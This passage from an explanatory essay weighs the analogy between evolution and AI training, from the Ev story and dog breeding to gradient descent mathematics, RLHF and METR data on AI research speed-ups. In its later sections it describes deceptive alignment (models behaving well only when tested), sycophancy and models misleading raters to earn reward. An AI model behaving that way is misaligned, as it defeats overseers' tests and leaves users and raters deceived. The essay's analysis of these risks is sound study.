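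Some human values are also far from any innate reward. A reader cited Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wants humanity to avoid wasting the resources of the distant universe. A defender of Pope's view replied that people get such aims from ideas that took thousands of years of culture to develop, and that developers could train AI systems to imitate the human thinking behind them. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that knowing a person's reward circuits is not enough to predict what they will end up caring about.

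The other gap is between what a designer intends and the values that result, because the designer must first turn the intention into a reward. Human brains get reward from sex, sweetness and company, which are imperfect stand-ins for IGF. One reader guessed that evolution did not use better ones because they were too hard to instil. Evolution also had millions or billions of experimental runs, and a bad result in one was unlikely to ruin the whole species. Developers of a very powerful AI may get far fewer attempts. Byrnes expects them to take some inspiration from the brain's learning algorithm but mostly ignore its reward system, and to start with easy, obvious rewards.

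### Ev, the designer who went away

Evolution is an awkward stand-in for an AI company because, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, it is not a person and has no goals. That essay grants that there is nothing fundamentally wrong with asking readers to imagine a goal for evolution. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes goes further and tries to repair the analogy by imagining a designer.

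Ev is a clever but not omniscient demigod who works 100,000 years ago, when humans already had roughly today's anatomy and intelligence. She wants each human to have about as high an IGF as possible, given what the others are like. She first gives humans a powerful learning algorithm so that they can learn about the world for themselves. Then she chooses their innate drives, each for a sensible reason. Pain will keep them from injuring themselves, and sweet food will be rewarding, more so when they are hungry. She tests groups of humans in the Africa of the time, makes some adjustments, and leaves. In 2025 she returns to see how they are doing.

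In this story, Ev corresponds to the programmers, within-lifetime learning corresponds to the training of an AGI, and adult humans correspond to trained AGIs, which keep learning as adults do. The 100,000 years correspond to a period in which AGIs figure things out and act on their own, without people understanding and approving the details.

Ev would recognise much of how people behave today, since they still enjoy sweet food and sex, much as Kaj Sotala says. But some people care deeply about where Jupiter is in the sky or which tattoo to get. Others dislike parts of her design and change them, by taking Ozempic to reduce their hunger or Adderall to improve their attention. She gave people a taste for novelty so that they would explore the land around them, but they can also satisfy it by playing video games at home. Byrnes thinks technology tends to stimulate innate drives more and more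 directly, even though individuals often avoid the most direct ways of stimulating them. He thinks our strongest values still centre on other people mainly because current technology is poor at triggering our social instincts. He worries that AI companions will be better at it, and notes that one provider, Character.ai, claimed to be handling 20,000 queries a second.

Some of what Ev finds is good news for AI developers. Humans have not died out, and most of them still want children. Many of the surprises were predictable, so a more careful designer might have avoided them. Ev also did nothing for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test a system in a closed environment, look inside it, and correct it while it works. Byrnes regards the ability to correct a system while it works as the most important difference between Ev's situation and ours.

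Ev's tests went well, which is worrying because nobody in Pleistocene Africa wanted IGF as such. Their drives produced roughly the behaviour she was after, and the missing goal mattered much more once people could remake their surroundings. More thorough tests in the same place might not have revealed this. Byrnes has seen plenty of human behaviour and can introspect, yet he says he is radically uncertain about what future humans will do. He also expects some developers to be careless about the drives they install. He gives the example of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, whose proposals he believes would lead to callous power-seeking.

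Pope's objection about separate runs does not apply to the story, because it compares a designer's expectations with the results and does not require the people Ev tested to be the same people she finds later. But the story is weaker as evidence because Ev is fictional. The storyteller decides how much she foresees, and no real designer with knowledge of the future ever tried to make humans want IGF. Byrnes admits that we can't say whether she would be pleased, because he is free to invent whatever goal she had. The story best shows that a competent designer can be surprised. How much that should worry us depends on whether anyone leaves AI systems alone long enough to become like Ev's humans, and a system that people check every day is quite unlike them.

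### Breeding dogs

In 2026 another critic, replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed selective breeding as a better comparison. The critic objected that developers, unlike evolution, choose the text and tasks on which they train a model, much as a breeder chooses an animal's surroundings and which animals reproduce. Dogs are the natural example because people bred them largely to get along with people. Over about ten thousand years, dogs have developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a stronger release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see a human face. Many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation, and most of the breeds that do were bred to be aggressive.

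Breeding also resembles AI training in a way that human learning does not, because a breeder can decide what to select for and an AI developer can decide what to reward. A parent cannot change which experiences a child's brain finds rewarding, and people can enjoy cruelty or successful cheating. The critic thinks developers might therefore be able to produce systems that behave better than people do.

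The critic also described limits to the comparison. Breeders have to wait for useful variation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight, a difference the critic counted in AI's favour. It would also be hard to breed dogs with an inborn concept as complicated as human welfare. A language model can learn that concept from text, though it may not act on it. A superintelligent dog might not be safe, either. It might love its owners and still replace them with creatures it found to be even better owners, or push humanity aside while building a world for dogs. The critic replied that breeders would have time to select for better goals as the dogs became cleverer, and that developers could likewise improve a model's goals and abilities together. Even so, the critic did not think any analogy could replace studying trained networks, which sometimes change character after a little further training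 in ways that people usually don't.

Breeding still has two levels. A breeder changes the genes of a population, but each puppy has to learn from its own experience, so a well-bred dog that grows up neglected may turn out badly. Breeding adds to evolution somebody who chooses and keeps watching. Breeders have always lived beside their dogs and been able to stop a dangerous one from breeding. Ev gave up that kind of control when she left, and developers would lose it too if a system became able to resist them.

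## Does gradient descent differ from natural selection in ways that matter?

The dog breeding analogy, the story of Ev and the original comparison with apes all depend on selection and gradient descent changing things in roughly the same way. In theory, the two are more similar than critics sometimes suggest. They differ more in the conditions they operate under, such as where new variants come from, how much information they can store, and who sets the objective.

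### One generation as a gradient step

The Price equation, used above for a gene's share of a population, works equally well for a trait that varies by degree, such as height. If children on average match their parents, so that inheritance itself doesn't push the trait up or down, the mean again changes by Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* in one generation, with *z* now standing for an individual's value of the trait. Suppose everyone is close to the mean. Over such a narrow range, a graph of fitness against the trait is nearly a straight line with slope *w*′(*z̄*). The covariance is then about Var(*z*) × *w*′(*z̄*), and average fitness is about *w*(*z̄*). Dividing the slope of fitness by fitness gives the slope of its logarithm, so

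Δ*z̄* ≈ Var(*z*) × (log *w*)′(*z̄*)

Under the Lande equation, selection changes a population's average trait by the trait's variance times the gradient of log fitness. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives this equation from the Price equation for many traits at once. If the loss is minus the logarithm of fitness, the gradient descent update has the same form, with the variance as the step size.

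Suppose a trait *z* has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 in a population, and log fitness is −(*z* − 3)²/2, which peaks at 3. The slope of log fitness at 1 is 2, so selection shifts the mean by about 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Gradient descent on the loss (*z* − 3)²/2, starting at 1 with a step size of 0.01, also moves by 0.02. If the trait follows a bell curve, the exact shift under selection is 0.0198. *Direct From Darwin* (2026), which derives gradient-based training methods from evolutionary principles, includes a correction for the curvature of log fitness. In this example, the correction divides the slope by 1.01, which gives the exact shift.

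After that first step, the two processes diverge a little because selection reduces the variance to about 0.0099. Without new mutations, the mean would take 100 generations to cover half the distance to 3. If mutation restores the variance each generation, it takes about 70, almost exactly as many steps as gradient descent needs.

Selection can also change traits that have no effect on fitness. Suppose a second trait has a covariance of 0.005 with the first. It will rise by 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 in the first generation because the first trait is rising. Plain gradient descent would not change the second trait.

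Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts both processes into one formula:

Δ*θ̄* = **M f** + **b** + **ξ**

Here **f** is the slope of performance, **M** determines how far each parameter moves in response, **b** covers additional terms such as momentum, and **ξ** is noise. In natural selection, **M** is the population's existing table of variances and covariances, whereas the designer of a learning algorithm chooses it.

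The formula also covers Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Frank describes it as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Because it fits so many procedures, we can't use it to predict whether the systems they produce will have the goals someone intended.

### Evolving a network's weights

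Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived a closer link by applying a simple kind of evolution to a neural network. Their procedure mutates the network by adding to each weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. If the loss does not rise, the procedure keeps the mutant. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, it keeps the mutant with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*) and otherwise goes back to the old network. A larger *β* makes this test stricter.

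This procedure never calculates a slope, but as the mutations get smaller, the weights on average follow gradient descent with a step size of *βσ*²/2, which is about 0.0001 when *β* = 1,000 and *σ* = 0.00045. If the test is strict enough to reject every mutant with a higher loss, the average path still goes straight downhill, but the length of each step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

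The researchers tested the strict version on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, trained to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 separate mutation runs was essentially the same, parameter by parameter, as the network trained by gradient descent. They concluded that networks trained in the two ways would also generalize in the same way. If so, the fact that mutation is blind doesn't by itself lead to different goals, which supports the analogy.

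However, the result holds for an average over many runs, and human evolution happened only once. In a looser test, where the procedure sometimes accepted worse mutants, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it. The match also breaks down when mutations are large, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, in which networks in a population exchange material or change their structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Most importantly, the mutations in their study changed the network's weights directly, whereas a genetic mutation changes the instructions for growing a brain that then learns.

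### The dispute over mixing and speciation

A forum post written to defend the analogy reached a similar result. It modelled a parent with two offspring, the fitter of which is more likely to become the next parent. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the fitness function stays fixed, the average step points up the slope of fitness. The post then sketched a version with a whole population and sexual recombination. As long as every part of the population eventually mixes with every other, each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears, and the population again moves up the slope.

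Another forum writer objected that this assumption rules out new species from the start. The writer argued that a population spread over a region of a network's possible weights would soon split into separate branches, and so would resemble many gradient descent runs instead of one. The author agreed that the model excludes speciation but thought this irrelevant to the analogy. That seems right for the claim about goals, because each branch still improves on the same kind of score, and the existence of other branches doesn't bring any one branch's goals closer to that score.

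The critic also objected that the two processes have different noise. Ordinary training estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, so its noise depends on the data. If two weights always matter to the same examples, the noise moves them together, whereas random mutations move them independently. The model in *Direct From Darwin* is closer to batch training, because its fitness landscape changes from one generation to the next, much as each batch of examples differs from the last. On average, a lineage follows the average slope until that slope is zero. A lasting change in conditions can then set it moving again.

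The critic's best point was that, by the author's standard for "equivalent", nearly any trial-and-error method with small enough steps would count as gradient descent. In the author's model, everything except fitness is the same in all directions, so only the slope of fitness could give the steps a direction. The author accepted that the two kinds of noise had not been shown to match, and later wrote that specific evidence about AI systems would easily override conclusions drawn from natural selection.

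The mathematics supports the modest conclusion that both processes make small local changes that tend to raise a score. Defenders of the goals claim need little more than this, because different goals can earn the same score, as the maze agents showed. A difference between the two processes therefore weakens the goals claim only if it affects which of those goals a system ends up with.

### Blind mutation and directed change

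Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for every weight and uses these to adjust all the weights, while natural selection acts only on a mutation's overall effect. In a network with 7,489 parameters, a random direction typically has about 0.9% of its length along the direction of steepest improvement, and with a billion parameters it has about 0.0025%.

Selection also depends on the variants that exist. *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection* starts from a model in which each variant's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how far its fitness is above or below the average. Without mutation, the variant that eventually takes over is the fittest of those present at the start. Gradient descent can give a weight a value that no earlier version of the network had.

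Critics count this precision as an advantage for developers, but it helps only if the unwanted behaviour happens in training and lowers the score. If a red-seeking maze agent has met only red doors, the slope for changing its goal is zero, and calculating the slope more precisely will not help.

Gradient descent's greater precision matters when two goals lead to slightly different scores. An animal with a small disadvantage may outbreed its rivals by luck, so natural selection often fails to remove small faults. Gradient descent can respond to a slight loss in every batch, so it can act against a wrong goal that lowers performance even a little, whether through wasted computation or occasional odd choices. This makes some wrong goals less likely, but it does not affect those that leave performance unchanged.

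### How much a genome can hold

A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, many times the size of the human genome. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Byrnes thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm. He contrasts this with a school of thought that gives learning a smaller role, which he associates with Steven Pinker and with Cosmides and Tooby. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school. If genes determine less of the adult mind, selection had less direct control over what adults want.

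A commenter in the forum dispute objected to the analogy mainly because natural selection controlled humans only indirectly. The commenter argued that this left a lot of slack, which humans could exploit because they had large brains and language, whereas with gradient descent, whoever controls the training data can shape the circuits in a model's "brain" as desired.

The forum derivation's author thought this claim was much too strong. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. That second network is a little like innate reward circuits because it comes between what the designers want and what the model learns. If it rewards the wrong things, the model will learn the wrong things, even though gradient descent changes the weights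 directly.

Capacity therefore supports both sides of the dispute over the goals claim. A large network has far more room than a genome to specify a goal exactly, but it also has room for more ways of producing the behaviour its trainers reward. Many of these are special-case habits that agree with the intended goal only on the training data, and we can't tell from the network's size whether it will learn them or the goal.

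### Whether the target exists in advance

Critics often say the most important difference is that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, whereas a language model can already describe what people want from an AI.

In a forum exchange, one participant tested the missing-concept explanation on a different goal, having grandchildren. Our ancestors understood what grandchildren were, and a person who simply tried to have as many as possible would probably have more descendants than someone with the usual mixture of motives. Yet evolution did not make this the main human aim. The participant felt better imagining two grandchildren than none, but worse imagining a hundred, and said that a love of reading had far more influence on everyday decisions. So something besides a missing concept must have kept selection from giving people a simple goal close to inclusive genetic fitness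 (IGF).

The participant suggested several possible reasons:

- Working out how each choice affects one's number of grandchildren may have taken more thought than it was worth.
- Early humans may not have been able to plan that far ahead.
- Selection adapts existing machinery and can get stuck with it.
- There may be no small genetic change that strengthens this one wish and leaves everything else alone.

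The last reason is probably weaker for AI, because the route from a network's weights to its concepts is shorter than the route from genes to thoughts. That route would become longer if a model did more of its reasoning and learning while running. Networks may also get stuck with existing machinery. The other participant expected a little further training to strengthen whatever a model already had that best explained the new examples, which might be the intended concept or something else that fits.

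Defenders also reply that a model could memorize a document about good values and still play a cruel character from its training data when a prompt calls for one. Developers have had some success in getting models to act on the concepts they learn. For example, models can learn to notice a distressed user's irrational belief and gently question it. But they can also learn to agree with the user, because training rewards them for being pleasant.

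People who understand IGF but don't pursue it show that a mind shaped without a concept need not adopt it as a goal after learning it. They are weaker evidence about language models, which learn about human wishes during pre-training and then receive further training. The concept of IGF is only two or three generations old, so selection has had almost no time to act on people who know about it. The human case therefore doesn't show what happens when training continues for a long time after a mind has learned the concept.

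### Choosing the examples

Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* argues both sides of this question. Simplicia, the optimist, compares evolution to training with sparse rewards. Selection depends only on the number of gene copies, so the drives it produces depend on accidents of the ancestral environment. Simplicia argues that developers can narrow the possible results far more by supplying billions of examples of the exact output they want. They can also control the finest details of a model's "ancestral environment".

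Doomimir, the pessimist, answers with cases where breeders controlled the environment and still got something they didn't want. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of limiting their breeding. When breeders selected the chickens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive birds that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia thinks a breeder who considered the selection pressures carefully could have predicted these results, since cannibalism was probably the simplest way to make an insect population smaller.

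Simplicia and Doomimir are closer than their tone suggests. Neither believes that training on a reward simply produces a system that wants that reward. Simplicia thinks the result depends on what developers train for and how, and that they can learn which training methods produce which goals and choose accordingly. Doomimir accepts this for arithmetic. He guesses that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic correctly for all inputs up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would also be correct for larger inputs. But he calls this a fact about one task and one search method, which gives no assurance about an AI's goals.

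He also doubts that developers have the understanding Simplicia expects them to use. When she mentions residual connections, which let signals skip layers and make deep networks easier to train, he replies that tricks like this improve the search without helping developers understand the program it finds.

Their disagreement about RLHF is more specific. Simplicia admits that a brute-force search for whatever makes people press a reward button would be terrifying. In practice, developers usually start with a network that imitates human text, and often penalize it for moving far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight *c* and an answer earns reward *r*, the ideal result of such training is

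new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*r*/*c*)

This has the same form as selection acting on existing variants without mutation. With *c* = 1, an answer that earns five points more than a typical one becomes about 148 times more likely relative to the typical one. If it started at one in a million, it would rise only to about one in 7,000. An alien scheme that the original network would almost never produce therefore stays rare unless its reward is far higher than a typical answer's. This protection is weaker if developers reduce the penalty, or if they train for so long that the model's main abilities come from this training.

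Doomimir replies that such a model seems to be working well because developers optimized it to seem good to them. The analogy may understate this risk from AI training. Natural selection depended on how many descendants an animal actually had, so an animal could not raise its fitness by merely seeming to have young, yet selection still produced proxy goals. Human raters can be wrong about an answer, so a model can also earn a high score by misleading them.

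### Bits, tests and correction

Doomimir argues that if a future that people survive requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, only about one in 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) possible sets of goals is good enough. (He calls this a trillion trillion trillionth, which would take about 120 bits.) He thinks current methods might supply a few bits, and compares hoping that this will be enough to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if a reconstruction were good but not exact. She suspects that the range of acceptable goals is larger than he says, but neither of them has a way to measure it.

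The amount of training data doesn't answer Doomimir's argument, because some examples reveal more about goals than others. A billion mazes with red doors reveal less about the maze agent's goal than a single maze with a blue door. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ candidate goals and each new test ruled out half of the remainder, 100 tests would leave only one. Unlike natural selection, developers can design such tests, and they can continue training after a model fails one. This difference bears on the claim about goals more directly than faster search or larger capacity does, because it lets developers distinguish goals that previously scored the same.

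Defenders have two replies. First, developers have to think of the right tests before a powerful AI changes its own surroundings. Second, a model that understands it is being tested might behave well for that reason, which Hubinger and colleagues described as deceptive alignment. If such a model can always tell when it is safe to misbehave, no behavioural test can distinguish it from a well-meaning one.

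Developers can also examine a network's internal workings, whereas natural selection involved no such inspection of brains. Simplicia's favourite example is a network trained on modular arithmetic. Researchers looked inside it and confirmed that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition. The same method could in principle distinguish two goals that lead to identical behaviour. Finding the goals of a large language model this way, if it has stable ones, is much harder than finding an algorithm for addition.

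## Does the rapid rise of human ability predict the same for AI?

Humans have gone from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons in the past 100,000 years, with much the same brains. Soares expects an AI's abilities to go well beyond its training in a similar way, without the AI needing to rewrite itself. Whether the human case supports this forecast depends on what caused the rise in human ability and whether the same cause is present in AI development.

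### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope attributes the rapid rise of human ability to culture. People pass part of what they learn to the next generation, whereas what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

To estimate how much this mattered, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. Each brain then makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation, while selection makes one. If only 1/10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, the equivalent of about 120,000 updates survives from each generation, and culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

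These inputs are guesses, and the calculation counts one generation of selection as equal to one brain update. Pope thinks the brain's updates are probably better. But selection acts on a whole population, and if one generation achieved as much as 1,000 brain updates, culture's lead would fall to about 120 times. That would still be a very large change of speed, so his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

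Pope argues that the abilities of individual brains rose smoothly as brains grew and their design improved, and that the leap came when humans began to use a huge amount of learning that had always gone to waste. He thinks AI developers have no such wasted learning to draw on, because they don't train millions of small models, delete each one and keep a slight change to the code. They put most of their compute into one large training run, since measured "scaling laws" show that this produces the most ability. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from small models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Pope doubts that all the tuning before the final run used as much compute as the run itself.

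Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste in biology, but each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before. If the factor were ten, recovering everything spent on all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest run. Researchers have also tried training with an outer process that shapes an inner learner. One such method spent 10 to 40 times as much compute on the inner learner as on the outer process, which is still far below a billion times as much. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner compute.

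Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out the training data they need. For example, a system weak at bioengineering could run its own rapid cycle of biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, and easier to handle because researchers can already experiment with early versions. He also expects the gains to be less general. People became good at many things by collecting knowledge in one field after another, so he sees no reason for an AI to become skilled in many fields at once without data from them.

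He worries more about the data route, because changing a model's training data can directly affect its values, whereas changing its architecture probably has little effect on them. When developers train new models on the output of older ones, the effects over several rounds may be hard to predict.

### Was there really an unused reserve?

One critic of Pope argued that his account of human evolution is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes, since parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform the same action. If monkeys already have this much machinery for copying one another, it's odd that selection didn't produce such a large gain in them.

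The critic suggested that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas are copied, varied and selected much as genes are. An idea spreads if each person who holds it passes it on to more than one other person on average, and otherwise it dies out. Suppose 100 people know a technique and each teaches it to an average of 0.9 others, who do the same. The 20th round of teaching reaches about 12 people. If the average is 1.1, it reaches about 670. A small improvement in memory or speech could therefore have had an enormous effect, even without a billion-fold reserve of ability to draw on.

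On this account, children's great capacity to absorb knowledge might result from culture, since humans have evolved for roughly ten thousand generations in surroundings shaped by it. The critic compared Pope's inference to explaining chihuahuas by saying that their wild ancestors had a store of unused loyalty and harmlessness.

A commenter defended Pope by pointing out that these other channels carry far less than speech. A dam changes the young beaver's surroundings but doesn't teach it to build dams, and an imitator learns how to do something without learning why it works. On this view, Pope needs to claim only that animals do not keep improving on what earlier generations learned. Another reader pointed out that farming brought a second jump long after people had culture. Farming may have increased the share of knowledge that survived, by allowing larger settlements and eventually written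 records. That would fit Pope's mechanism, but his arithmetic gives no reason to expect a second jump.

The history is too uncertain to support Pope's confidence that we know what caused the human leap and that AI lacks this cause. The same uncertainty weakens arguments that use the human leap to predict one in AI. Pope's critic accepted this, and was sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

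The critic also pointed out that GPT-4 forgets what a user explains to it once a new chat begins, whereas a person would remember. This is a stronger objection to Pope's case. Pope had argued that AI training lacks the waste that held animals back, but a model that forgets each session loses its learning much as an animal does at death.

### Having ideas, choosing among them and building on them

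Byrnes thinks Pope's account leaves out most of what makes progress possible. People have to come up with ideas, pass them on, select the good ones, and keep building on those with no fixed end. Pope writes mainly about passing ideas on, which language models already do very well.

Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them new data. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero could also improve by itself, because it could learn from a simulator of the game which positions led to wins. Developers can do something similar for mathematics with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. But people built mathematics for centuries without proof assistants. They could judge whether an idea was plausible and fitted with what they knew, and their judgement improved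 with practice.

Byrnes calls this ability discernment, and he thinks it matters most in fields such as business, law and philosophy, where no program can check the answer. Experimental scientists also need it to decide which measurements to make and what the results mean. He therefore calls it nonsense to estimate how far an AI could get beyond human knowledge by counting its new experiments, which he thinks Pope's account of progress through new data implies.

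When Byrnes wrote, he thought that released models had no significant selection or accumulation of their own, because what they worked out in a session did not change their permanent knowledge. Users had to supply both. He calls the move from such systems to ones that keep learning indefinitely on their own the sharp left turn. He distinguishes this from AI doing AI research, since humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with the same brains, and an AI that designs a better AI is more like early humans breeding cleverer children. He would bet that the move takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

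One reader replied that progress would probably stay gradual, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for pre-training rises as the 20th power of accuracy. On that estimate, a 10% gain in accuracy takes nearly seven times the compute. The estimate covers gains from adding compute to an existing method, so it doesn't rule out a better method of learning, which is what Byrnes has in mind. The reader also granted that the argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves.

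Byrnes noted in his essay that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might already be out of date. According to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), AI had helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years by late 2026. Mathematics is the field where developers can most easily check a model's answers automatically, so the result is weaker evidence of AI's ability in fields that depend on discernment alone.

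### How fast are abilities rising now?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the newer rate at about ten times a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It also forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute.

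Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR had few tasks that long, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

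Part of the apparent speed of AI progress may come from measuring ability by how long tasks take people. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a modest gain in ability, while a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger gain.

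The trend has held up better than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have found more skilled people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

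AI progress so far doesn't look like the change from genes to culture in Pope's calculation. AI time horizons have been growing exponentially, and their doubling time seems to have shortened by about half, whereas he estimates the human change at a factor of 100,000. But a benchmark of short, separate tasks might miss the open-ended learning that Byrnes describes, since it doesn't test whether a model can build on its own discoveries for months.

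In November 2026 METR published a broader set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also concluded that these abilities were getting harder to measure. The new tests included longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By that account, models designed new evaluations for METR researchers to score, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

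These results fit Byrnes's picture fairly well. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers find it harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction. Selection seems to be missing in fields without such a checker. The tests cover only one point in time, so they can't show how long the weakness will last.

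### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI systems now contribute to AI research, which was Pope's first route to fast progress. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it had access to interviews with staff and to results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The factor was 1.9 on the benchmark index it used, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

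METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, some of them estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the whole company.

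Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help competitors. The result also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Anthropic's model Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

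A doubling is tiny beside the human leap, which supports Pope's expectation that this mechanism would be less abrupt. But he expected the sharp change once AI contributes more than people do, and Anthropic does not seem to have reached that point. Another critic of Pope had already objected that a process can be gradual from year to year and still be sudden by any historical standard. Farming societies lasted for millennia and industrial ones for centuries before computers, so going from the first useful AI researchers to vastly superhuman ones in a few years would be sudden by comparison. The same critic thought that AI systems preparing training data for their successors closely resemble people preparing lessons for their children, and Pope himself explains the human rise by that kind of teaching.

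Whether a speed-up of this kind keeps growing is a separate matter. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The question is whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in AI adds 1.5% to research labour, each 1% of labour adds 0.6% to total effort, and each 1% of effort improves AI by 0.8%. One trip around this loop turns the first 1% into a further 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72%. Each later trip adds less, and the total improvement approaches about 3.6%. If each 1% of labour instead added 0.9% to effort, each trip would return 1.08% for every 1%, and the gains would grow without limit in this model. The threshold works like the one for ideas that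 people pass on to slightly more or slightly fewer than one other person.

Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. A doubling in the speed of progress is also evidence against some economists' prediction that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold it back almost immediately, though a shortage could still do so later. He therefore now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderately more likely that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

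Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence on the other side. It uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff work with AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail, so he does not directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. The two findings are compatible if AI has become much better at checkable tasks and people still join those tasks together, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff described.

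### Does good behaviour carry over less far than ability?

Even a very sharp rise in an AI's abilities would be less alarming if its good behaviour increased with them. Soares's attractor argument predicts that it would not. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues the opposite.

His main reason is that judging is easier than doing. In training from human feedback, the network that scores answers is often just a small layer or two on top of the main model, and this works reasonably well. Checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually do fine by assuming it's bad, but there is no similarly simple rule for an AI that is unsure how to achieve something. Byrnes notes that he does not know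 how to make a super-plague but is certainly against making one.

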